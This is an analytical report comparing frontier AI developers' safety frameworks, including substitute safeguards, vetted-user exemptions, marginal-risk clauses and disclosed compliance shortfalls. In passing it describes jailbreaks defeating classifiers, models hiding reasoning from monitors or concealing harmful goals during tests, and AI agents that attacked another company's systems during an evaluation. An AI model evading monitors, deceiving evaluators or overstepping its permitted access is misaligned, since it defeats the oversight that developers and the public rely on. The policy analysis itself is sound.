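The example assumed a numerical rule. A developer may instead promise "classifiers" or "monitoring" in its safety framework without specifying how much they must catch. As with some older prescriptive rules, there is then no definite standard that a substitute must match to be "as safe", and the developer can choose a low baseline after seeing its own results.

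A safety case can at least reveal that nobody has measured how well the required safeguard works. Buhl and colleagues say that safety cases make developers state assumptions that their frameworks leave implicit, such as that a model below a certain capability threshold poses no unacceptable risk. Similarly, a developer proposing a substitute would have to state how well it thinks the required safeguard works, and a reviewer could ask for the evidence. But someone would still have to make the missing measurement, and revealing that it is missing protects nobody if the adjudicator approves the substitute anyway.

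The developer can often fill part of the gap by testing both safeguards against the same attacks. This shows which one stops more of them, even if the developer does not know how many attacks the original has prevented. But the result depends heavily on the choice of attacks. On OpenAI's fixed set of high-risk biology requests, Astra refused 97.3% and the main GPT-5.6 model only 5.8%. As OpenAI points out, the older model was bound to do badly because attacker models had written those requests specifically to defeat earlier models. Half the requests came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, which makes Astra's score more convincing but does not make the comparison fair. A fairer test would give new attackers the same amount of time against each safeguard.

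If the required safeguard no longer exists or never ran, the developer can't compare the substitute with it and has to argue that the system is safe enough in absolute terms. That requires an agreed limit on risk and much more evidence about how attacks lead to harm. But under an absolute standard, a substitute can't pass merely by matching an ineffective safeguard, as it could in a comparison.

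## What substitute safeguards do AI developers' frameworks allow?

Most AI developers' frameworks now set an absolute standard, under which the developer must reduce the risk to an acceptable level by whatever means it chooses. The developer can replace a filter with a monitor without asking for an exception, because the framework doesn't require the filter, but it must still argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

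Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, listed particular safeguards for each level of danger. A company that commits to specific safeguards needs a rule for cases where one of them isn't ready. Anthropic's 2024 policy had such a rule, but the company removed it in 2026, along with the fixed standards it applied to.

### Anthropic's move from lists to arguments

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required ASL-3 safeguards for models that crossed certain capability thresholds. In version 2 of its policy, from October 2024, it made the ASL-3 requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused". The company had to build several layers of defence, have people try to defeat them, watch for misuse and repair weaknesses quickly, but it could choose its own filters and monitors.

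Version 2 also covered models that crossed a threshold before their safeguards were ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, could approve interim measures. These had to give "the same level of assurance" as the ASL-3 standard but be faster or simpler to put in place. Anthropic might block the model's answers on a dangerous subject, pass those questions to a less capable model, or make its monitoring more sensitive. To protect the weights, it might keep them on a dedicated, isolated network. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights.

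An interim measure was an alternative means of compliance, not an exemption, because Anthropic still had to maintain the same level of safety. But version 2 did not explain how to show that an interim measure gave equal assurance, and it set no deadline for replacing the measure with the full standard.

A deadline for a stopgap is useful because the people who approve it in a hurry may be wrong that it is as good as the standard. If they are right, leaving it in place does no harm. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2008 that some American nuclear plants had relied for years on fire patrols that were supposed to be temporary.

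The risk also depends on whether customers notice the stopgap. If a model refuses every question about viruses, biologists who pay for it will complain, which gives the company a commercial reason to finish the permanent safeguards. Customers hardly notice more sensitive monitoring, so it could stay in place for years without anyone pressing for something better.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, has no clause on interim measures because it sets no fixed future standard that a company could miss. Anthropic still uses the name "ASL-3" for protections already in place. For more capable models, it found a list of controls "overly rigid" and now describes the argument a developer should be able to make.

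Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, the latest found, covers models that can significantly help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons. The developer of such a model should make a strong argument that using the model or stealing its weights will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says this will "likely require" safeguards that are hard to jailbreak reliably and precautions against opportunistic theft. If a model could replace the scarce experts needed to design new weapons, the argument would also have to cover well-funded teams.

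Some safety arguments may not depend on a safeguard. Anthropic expects its earliest arguments that an AI system won't sabotage important work to rely heavily on the system not being capable enough to do so. This argument is legitimate, but it no longer applies once the company trains a more capable model.

These arguments are Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow them if its rivals do not. It makes firmer promises in its plans for itself.

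### What does "equally or more robust" mean?

For the threshold on known weapons, Anthropic may change the details of its ASL-3 protections, but it promises to keep "equally or more robust measures over time" and publish updates in its Risk Reports. Anthropic itself judges whether replacement measures meet this standard.

Part of the test requires the filters to be at least as robust as Anthropic's initial Constitutional Classifiers, which the company trained using written rules about permitted and forbidden content. In early 2025 it published tests of an early version, in which machine-written attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the unguarded model and 4.4% of the time against the guarded one. In a public contest soon afterwards, four participants got answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

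The policy does not specify which kind of result a replacement has to match. Anthropic could therefore test both filters on old attacks, which favour the newer filter, instead of giving new attackers equal time against each.

Risk can also rise while a filter stays equally robust, because each successful jailbreak does more damage if the model behind the filter has become more useful to a weapon-maker. Anthropic says it expects to keep meeting its industry-wide standard for this threshold but cannot guarantee that it will do so against attackers who adapt.

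Anthropic separately promises that, for every safeguard described in a Risk Report, it will either keep its practice in line with the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". A deviation therefore does not breach the policy if the company reports it. The next report must also discuss how the deviation affected the overall risk.

Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, and the information in each may be up to 30 days old at publication. If the company changed a safeguard just after one report's cut-off date, outsiders might not hear about it for about seven months. The nuclear rule lets owners wait much longer, up to 24 months, before summarising their changes.

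But the owner of a nuclear plant has to pass eight tests before making a change on its own authority. Anthropic only has to make "a strong attempt" to ensure that ongoing changes do not significantly increase the risk, and temporary changes are exempt from this condition. The policy doesn't define "temporary" either, so part of the old gap in the rule on interim measures remains. The gap may even be wider now, because a temporary deviation no longer has to provide the same assurance as the measure it replaces.

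### OpenAI's sufficiency test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning harm that kills or seriously injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework does not specify how small the remaining risk must be.

To choose safeguards for a release, OpenAI first identifies the plausible ways the harm could happen. For each one, it picks safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and a level of performance that each must reach. A Safeguards Report combines this information with an assessment of the remaining risk and any important limitations. A group of company leaders reviews the report and can ask for more tests or recommend release, stronger safeguards, or different terms of release.

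The report can rely on several kinds of claims, some about people who misuse a model and others about misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions.

| Source of the danger | Claim | What OpenAI would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | Robustness | Users can't get the dangerous help, even with jailbreaks |
| Malicious user | Usage monitoring | Monitors stop or catch users before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale |
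| Malicious user | Trust-based access | The people with access will not use the model to cause this harm |
| Misaligned model | Lack of autonomous capability | The model can't carry out the harm by itself |
| Misaligned model | Value alignment | The model applies human values in new situations without instructions |
| Misaligned model | Instruction alignment | The model follows its instructions, and these rule out the harm |
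| Misaligned model | System oversight | People and AI monitors detect and prevent harmful actions |
| Misaligned model | System architecture | The model lacks the access or permissions it would need |

At least one of these claims must cover each plausible known route to severe harm. OpenAI can therefore replace one kind of safeguard with an entirely different kind. Suppose criminals might use a model to find flaws in hospital software. OpenAI could train the model to refuse, monitor its users closely, or give access only to verified security staff. Even a model that never refused could meet this requirement if OpenAI had good enough evidence about the model's users.

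OpenAI's framework gives examples of safeguards for each claim, but says they "should not be construed as a definitive checklist". It is firmer on security, where OpenAI says it will require the listed practices for models with High capability. Some of these practices are specific enough for an auditor to check, such as multi-factor authentication and on-call staff at all hours. Others, such as "defense in depth", are principles that very different systems could satisfy.

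OpenAI first applied the test to a model with Critical capability in 2026. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused internal Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra was over the threshold and that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

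OpenAI combined several of the claims in the table. It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, ran classifiers on conversations, and at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It relied on the model's training and on monitors that could stop an unauthorised action to guard against misalignment. The announcement gave results for some of these safeguards but didn't estimate the remaining risk, so readers could not tell how close the decision was.

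For Critical models, the 2025 framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Compliance with such an instruction is easier to check, so people can argue about whether a company obeyed it, as they did over Astra.

### The promised rewrite and the second OpenAI framework

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI said that it "will evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring together its safeguards for training and release. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for training as still in progress. The company said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model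 learns by trial and reward. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI does not appear to have released a new version of its Preparedness Framework by early December, so the April 2025 version is the latest known.

OpenAI published a second framework in May 2026 to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The new document covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, for which OpenAI prefers monitoring models after release to testing them beforehand.

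OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses much the same test for safeguards. OpenAI tailors them to the model and its release, and will not deploy the model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. The framework's list of security measures is explicitly "non-exhaustive".

OpenAI's framework usefully adds a written justification for accepting the risk, which must include foreseeable conditions under which the justification "may no longer hold". For example, if OpenAI relied on a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, it could write that the justification no longer holds once the model learns to hide that reasoning. Similarly, the FAA records what a manufacturer must maintain for an equivalence finding to stay valid. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models, and publishes its reasons for material changes to the framework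 within 30 days.

### Letting vetted users past the filters

A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses will also block some people who make vaccines, so developers relax the filter for users they have vetted. To compensate for the relaxed filter, Anthropic's 2024 plan called for assessing whether a partner was trustworthy and whether its intended use was beneficial.

Version 2 of the policy allowed such exemptions only if other controls gave equivalent assurance. A system open to the public had to withstand intensive attacks by testers. For trusted users, internal use and safety testing, Anthropic could instead rely on a combination of access controls and monitoring. Version 3.4 includes access controls for exempted users in the ASL-3 protections, but it does not repeat the equivalence condition or require the company to publish how many users are exempt.

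Suppose a filter lets through one dangerous request in 100. Without it, a malicious user gets 100 times as much dangerous help from the same number of requests. To keep the risk per user the same, vetting would have to make malicious people roughly 100 times rarer among exempt users than among everyone else. If determined attackers can already get past the filter, removing it adds less risk, so the vetting doesn't have to exclude as many malicious people.

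Vetting fails in different ways from a filter. It doesn't stop a thief who takes over an approved account, so the developer still needs secure logins and monitoring. It also can't reliably identify a trusted expert who turns out to be dangerous. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence scientist sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, and he would presumably have passed most developers' checks.

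OpenAI calls the same idea trust-based access. Its framework suggests verifying users' identities, limiting how much they can use the model and gradually widening the group. The only evidence it suggests for showing that this works is a gradual release with careful monitoring for abuse. For robustness, it suggests expert attacks, public bounties for jailbreaks and standard test sets, most of which a developer can run before release. Since most of the evidence for trusting a group of users comes after they have access, there is good reason to start with a small group.

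OpenAI varies Astra's safeguards by user. It expands access for advanced defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue, while the model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers high-risk. Misclassifying a user can therefore expose the public to more risk or keep a legitimate defender from getting help.

### How the frameworks compare

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The terms below for Google DeepMind, Amazon and xAI come from the 2025 versions of their frameworks. Later versions may differ, particularly because California's law on these frameworks took effect in January 2026.

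| Framework | What is fixed | What may be replaced | Test for the safeguards | Published record | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2 (2024–25) | The ASL-3 standard | The methods of meeting it, and the standard itself through interim measures | Same level of assurance | Summaries of capability and safeguard reports | None for interim measures |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Minimum strength of current protections | Individual measures | Equally or more robust | Risk Reports, including deviations | None, but a new report at least every six months |
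| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Capability thresholds and some security practices | Almost any safeguard against misuse or misalignment | Risk "sufficiently" minimised | Safeguards and reasons for release, with redactions | None, but a yearly review of the framework |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | A written justification for each accepted risk | Safeguards and security measures | Remaining risk acceptable | System cards or other reports at launch | None, but a six-monthly check on safety reports |
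| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | A safety case before general release, and recommended security levels | Safeguards against misuse | An internal body finds the safety case adequate | Model cards and safety reports | None stated |
| Amazon (February 2025) | No release without adequate safeguards | The safeguards themselves | Risk appropriately mitigated | Evaluation information at launch | None stated |
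| xAI (August 2025) | A maximum rate of answers to forbidden questions | The methods of staying below it | Fewer than 1 in 20 answered | Model cards | None stated |

Google DeepMind's framework is the closest to the third version of Anthropic's. When a model reaches a capability level that could lead to serious misuse, the company develops safeguards and a safety case together. The framework mentions safety training, monitoring and user verification only as examples. It is more specific about protecting model weights, matching each capability level to a recommended level on a security scale from the research institute RAND.

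Amazon promises not to deploy a model that has crossed one of its thresholds unless its safeguards appropriately mitigate the risk, for example by stopping malicious users from reliably getting it to use the dangerous ability. It retests the model with the safeguards in place. OpenAI relied on a similar method until 2025, when it dropped the method as "flawed" because it wanted a more thorough assessment of each safeguard. A model with safeguards may refuse every question in an ordinary test but still answer when jailbroken, so the reliability of Amazon's method depends on the quality of the attacks it includes.

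xAI's number makes its framework easier to breach than the others. If the model answers 6% of the company's restricted questions, it has failed, whatever xAI thinks of the remaining risk. But the limit is generous towards a persistent user, who would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one answer in 59 independent attempts. xAI also chooses the questions, so it could stay below the limit by choosing easier ones.

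### Can a developer break a promise to be safe enough?

The usual criticism of outcome tests is that they set no specific requirement for a developer to breach. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, argues that the company never says what level of assurance its safeguards must provide. It concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because an unspecified selection of claims would be enough. SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates safety frameworks, made a similar objection to version 2 of Anthropic's framework in 2024, arguing that more general descriptions make it harder to hold a company to its commitments.

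The criticism is mostly right about OpenAI's wording. If a company promises to "sufficiently minimize" a risk and also judges what is sufficient, an outsider can say that the judgement was poor but will struggle to show that the company broke its promise. A breach is easier to show when the promise is specific. For example, if a company promises that two people must approve every change to a critical system, an employee can find a change that only one person approved.

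The problem is worse for claims about misalignment, as the same critique points out. OpenAI suggests that red-teaming, user reports and the record of earlier models could support a claim that a model has good values. But a model with harmful goals might act on them only rarely, or only after release, and would pass those tests. Several such weak claims could make a Safeguards Report look thorough without adding much evidence.

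Developers reply that fixed lists did not work well. Anthropic says that specific methods can become outdated as research advances, and in 2024 it concluded from its first year under its safety policy that the policy needed to be more flexible. Its evidence was modest. It had found four cases in which it fell short of the letter of the policy, including a round of tests that finished three days late. All four concerned how it tested models, so they don't show that a list of safeguards was too rigid.

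A better reason for flexibility is that a named filter becomes outdated once someone publishes an attack that gets around it. OpenAI's abandoned testing method also supports flexibility, because a company that had followed the old text exactly would have kept using a poor test. The critique of the 2025 framework also describes the old approach as worse.

Still, when a developer can revise its own list in weeks, the list is rigid mainly because others can see each revision and may accuse the company of weakening its promises. This visibility is useful to everyone else, though it may be uncomfortable for the developer.

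OpenAI has also shown that specific rules are workable. In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, its agents attacked another company's systems during an evaluation. OpenAI then required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models used tools. When the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watched. These rules are expensive to follow and will probably change, but an auditor could check whether staff had followed them.

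Anthropic concedes that its approach "creates a challenge", since developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument. It thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. Until then, a developer could still choose its own safeguards while giving outsiders a way to check them. OpenAI's framework already calls for each safeguard to meet a required level of performance. If the company published those levels before testing a model, readers of the system card could see whether the safeguards had met them. It would have to withhold some details that might help attackers, but it could usually publish a maximum miss rate, or the number of hours a safeguard must withstand testers' attacks, without revealing how the safeguard works.

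## May a developer lower its safeguards because a rival has weaker ones?

Several developers' frameworks leave room for this through a marginal-risk clause, which lets a developer take rivals' weaker safeguards into account when it sets or justifies its own. The argument is that a developer's stronger safeguards would prevent little harm if a rival's less protected model could cause the same harm anyway.

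An archive owner who wants to remove the sprinklers and put nothing in their place is asking for an exemption. The archive would become more dangerous, but the owner argues that the street as a whole would be hardly any worse off. Similarly, a developer that relies on a marginal-risk clause accepts that its own model may become less safe, but argues that the total risk to the world barely changes.

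Older industries rarely accept this argument. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, find it hard to imagine an airline or aircraft maker persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport rules do compare new systems with existing ones, but a new system must be no more dangerous than the state of the art. The closest parallel Williams and colleagues found is in biosecurity. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk, but those laboratories are under strict outside oversight.

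### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no such clause. The April 2025 version added one for cases where another developer has a model with High or Critical capability but lacks safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI could then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, such as biology, on four conditions:

1. It can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened.
2. It judges that the adjustment does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm.
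3. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

The first condition is hard to meet if OpenAI takes it seriously. Developers struggle to assess even their own models. In 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards while still unsure whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. A rival may also keep some of its safeguards secret or exaggerate its model's abilities. As Williams and colleagues point out, OpenAI could wrongly relax its own safeguards if it overestimated the rival's model or underestimated the rival's safeguards. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival that "releases" such a system, but the framework also covers a rival that develops one without releasing it. Facts about an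 unreleased model would be even harder for OpenAI to confirm.

Whether the second condition is met depends on the kind of harm. If a terrorist can already get a recipe from one model, a second source may add little. But if the danger is that a model might sabotage the systems it works on, each additional deployment creates another opportunity. An attacker might also combine two models with different strengths to do something that neither could do alone. The framework doesn't say how large an increase would be "meaningful".

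The third condition makes the clause more transparent than most corporate exceptions, though OpenAI does not have to invite comments before using it. The fourth is meant to avoid what OpenAI calls "a race to the bottom on safety". It sets no minimum for how much more protective OpenAI must remain, so a small margin would satisfy it.

The framework also lets rivals' behaviour influence a decision without requiring any of these conditions. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence of rivals' safeguards. A rival's careless release could therefore change what the group considers sufficient without OpenAI announcing an adjustment. The framework doesn't specify a level of assurance, so outsiders would struggle to notice if the standard fell.

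### Anthropic's reversed starting point

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In 2024 it broadened the clause to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that if it used the clause, it would press the US government to regulate.

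GovAI explains that under that policy, Anthropic started with a high level of safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match it. Since February 2026 it has started with a lower level, and it promises to raise its safeguards if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Appendix A of version 3.4 sets out these promises.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
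| It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and is well ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Its competitors are careful | Strong evidence that all those with highly capable models, now or soon, can make such an argument | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying as needed |
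| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is a significant improvement, at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research, for example because it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

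If a company can't find out what its rivals are doing, OpenAI's clause requires it to keep its safeguards. Under the new arrangement in Appendix A, Anthropic's stronger promises apply only if it can find out, and Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information.

The table also has no row for the case that worries people most, in which a rival has a highly capable model and poor safeguards. The second promise no longer applies if there is even one such rival, because it depends on all the companies. Anthropic would still have to follow the plans it set for itself, including the ASL-3 protections, and it says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

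Anthropic's Risk Report must include more analysis if the company concludes that systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, but decides to proceed partly because its own contribution to that risk is small. The report must then compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

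Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. If a marginal-risk argument plays "a major role" in a decision to proceed, the board and the trust must both approve the report. GovAI describes this approval as necessary whenever a decision is partly based on such an argument, but the policy requires it only when the argument's role is major, and doesn't specify who decides that.

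This procedure is stricter than anything in OpenAI's clause, but Anthropic must do the extra analysis only if it first declares that the risk is high. A company that wants to avoid the analysis has a reason to call the risk moderate.

### Other developers' versions

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen frameworks published by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. These were the frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The descriptions below follow the 2025 wording.

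Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but the new version still allowed the company to adjust its security level for a model that was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. This narrower exception is easier to defend than a general clause, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equally capable one is poorly guarded.

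Meta built the comparison with rivals into its threshold, counting a model as "critical" only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model". Under this test, if two companies had equally dangerous models, each could argue that its own made no difference, and neither model would count as critical. Meta would not have to lower any safeguards, because its framework would never have required the stricter ones. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test.

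Microsoft and Amazon asked how much a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. Microsoft explicitly counted models whose weights anyone can download among those tools, and Amazon's wording could cover other companies' models.

### How small increases add up

Suppose five developers each receive 10,000 dangerous requests a year, and each has a filter that misses 1% of them. In total, 500 requests get through. One developer, Company E, then releases a model with a filter that misses 10%, which raises the total to 1,400.

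The other four have clauses like OpenAI's, and each considers a rise of up to 5% in the total too small to be "meaningful". They take turns loosening their filters enough to raise the total by that amount.

| Stage | Requests that get through | Average miss rate of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Before Company E's release | 500 | 1% |
| After Company E's release | 1,400 | 1% |
| After each of the four has loosened once | 1,702 | 1.8% |
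| After each has loosened twice | 2,068 | 2.7% |
| After each has loosened three times | 2,514 | 3.8% |

No single decision raised the total by more than 5%, and all four companies are still more than twice as protective as Company E. But the total is 80% higher than after Company E's release, and the four together now let through more dangerous requests than Company E does. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" effect. They also warn that one defector could prompt many companies to act at once. If all four loosened their filters on the same day, each would calculate a 5% rise, but the total would rise by 20%.

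Each of the four must remain more protective than Company E, so lowering their safeguards in response to one another cannot take them below its standard. They have to keep their miss rates below 10%, which keeps the total below 5,000. But this limit depends on Company E, which has made no promises. If it loosened its filter to miss 20%, the limit on the total would rise to 10,000.

A fixed baseline would slow the slide much more. If each of the four had a single 5% allowance, measured from the total just after Company E's release, the total would stop at 1,680. If they shared one allowance, it would stop at 1,470. OpenAI's High threshold for biology already uses a fixed date, comparing a model with the tools available in 2021, but its marginal-risk clause doesn't.

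The example understates the case for the clause in one respect, because it assumes that people give up after one company refuses them. If Company E had no working filter, and its model were just as capable and easy to get, anyone the others refused could go there instead. Loosening another company's filter would then add no risk. Downloadable models come closest to this situation, because users can remove their safeguards. Loosening a filter can still add risk when the rival's filter stops nine requests in ten.

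### Would a lone pause make things worse?

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. GovAI largely agrees the problem is real and thinks a company should be honest about the promises it won't keep.

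A rival's weaker safeguards are a better reason to continue development than to weaken a filter. A developer that pauses for a long time could lose its lead, but one that keeps an affordable filter on a released model usually won't. Anthropic's policy partly reflects this difference, since the company promises to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. OpenAI's clause, however, could apply to any safeguard. Every company may also consider itself more responsible than its rivals, and any company that does could make the same argument.

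Critics say that these clauses reward the first developer to weaken its safeguards. That developer saves money and releases its model sooner, and its competitors move towards its lower standard instead of making it look reckless by keeping their own. Strict developers have some commercial protection because, as Williams and colleagues note, a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff. This advantage shrinks if all developers weaken their safeguards together.

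A recent slowdown provides a little evidence about what a developer loses by acting alone. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described Astra's delay as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September. OpenAI was therefore able to sustain a short, partial pause, but it might not be able to sustain one lasting a year.

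Both companies say the lasting solution is collective. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for joint action by developers and for government measures that change their incentives. Anthropic wants third parties to govern all the relevant developers. GovAI replies that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it believes its own argument.

### Has any developer used one of these clauses?

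No developer is publicly known to have lowered a safeguard under a marginal-risk clause, and OpenAI would have had to announce doing so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated all four threats it covered as low or very low. Two ratings rose in the August report, but neither went above "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic therefore did not have to do the extra analysis required when industry-wide risk is high.

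The lack of known cases is weaker evidence that developers haven't used the provisions that don't require an announcement. If OpenAI's safety group gave more weight to baseline risk, or Meta decided that a model was not unique, neither framework would require the company to disclose that rivals had affected the decision.

A developer can also change its framework instead of using the clause. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a leading developer's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Anthropic changed its framework in 2026. GovAI describes three options the company had: leave its promise to pause in place and honour it, leave it in place but use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. Anthropic dropped the promise but did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

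## What happened when developers departed from the wording of their frameworks?

Developers have departed from other parts of their frameworks more openly. Anthropic disclosed four shortfalls in 2024. Critics have since accused OpenAI, xAI and Google of breaking their frameworks, and each company answered that it had complied or that the model was safe anyway.

What a company has to show depends on how it departs from the rule. If it reinterprets or rewrites the text, it doesn't have to show that safety is maintained. A company commits a plain breach when it doesn't do what the text requires and has neither permission nor a plausible alternative reading.

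### Anthropic's four shortfalls in 2024

In October 2024, as it replaced the first version of its policy, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the old one.

| What the policy called for | What Anthropic did | Its explanation | What it changed | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests every three months | Finished one round three days late | The extra time made the tests better | The interval, to six months | Plain breach, though minor |
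| Particular placeholder tasks for testing autonomy | Used other tasks without amending the policy | The new tasks were a stronger test | The ambiguous wording | Substitution |
| Tests that bring out what a model can do | Left out some basic techniques | Seriously underestimating the model was unlikely | Its tracking of such gaps | Plain breach |
| A safety margin for a sixfold increase in scale | In one field, relied on observation and rough predictions | Its methods could not predict so far ahead with confidence | The policy, to acknowledge this | Exemption, which it granted itself |

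The third shortfall matters most because a model tested without the missing techniques can look weaker than it is, so a company could wrongly conclude that the model was below a threshold. These techniques included letting a model try several times and keeping its best answer, and asking it to reason step by step. Anthropic had recorded the gap in an internal report and judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk.

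Anthropic discovered, assessed and excused these shortfalls itself, and in three of the four cases it changed the policy's wording afterwards. When tests ran three days late, Anthropic reasonably argued that a longer interval would prevent rushed, lower-quality testing, but a power to grant short extensions would have dealt with the delay while keeping the original interval. The FAA, for example, lets aircraft owners ask for a different deadline under an airworthiness directive without changing the deadline for everyone else.

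Nobody penalised Anthropic, and the company promised to track its compliance better. Outsiders would probably never have learned about the missing techniques if Anthropic had not disclosed them.

### The insider footnote

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop people stealing a model's weights. Until May 2025, the only insiders it explicitly excluded from the threats it covers were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a foreign intelligence service. On 14 May, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders. It defined these as people who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights, so an employee with that access counted as sophisticated even if they knew little about stealing data.

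Eight days after amending its framework, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. The company described the amendment as a minor revision. The day after the release, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened its requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them.

The timing makes that suspicion reasonable but does not prove it, because Anthropic did not say whether it would have failed the older standard. Its October 2024 plans included measures against insiders, such as multiple clearance levels, an insider-threat programme and a rule that more than one person must authorise access to the weights. The amendment did not cancel these measures, but it removed the promise that they would be strong enough to stop an employee with access, the person a foreign government would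 most want to recruit.

Anthropic amended the standard, although version 2 of its policy also allowed interim measures. To use one, the company would have had to argue that its protections against insiders were as good as the standard required. The amendment made that argument unnecessary by changing what the standard covered. The amendment stayed in force until Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

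### When Anthropic found a threshold hard to rule out

In March 2025, Anthropic set a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had mitigated them.

By the launch of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic was struggling to rule out that its models had crossed this threshold. It promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. In February 2026 it published one for Claude Opus 4.6, but maintained that the model was still below the threshold. Anthropic acknowledged that its assessments had become "more subjective than we would like".

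Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, criticised the improvised reasoning behind Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4.6. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the criticism was fair and noted that Brown had also credited Anthropic for being open about it.

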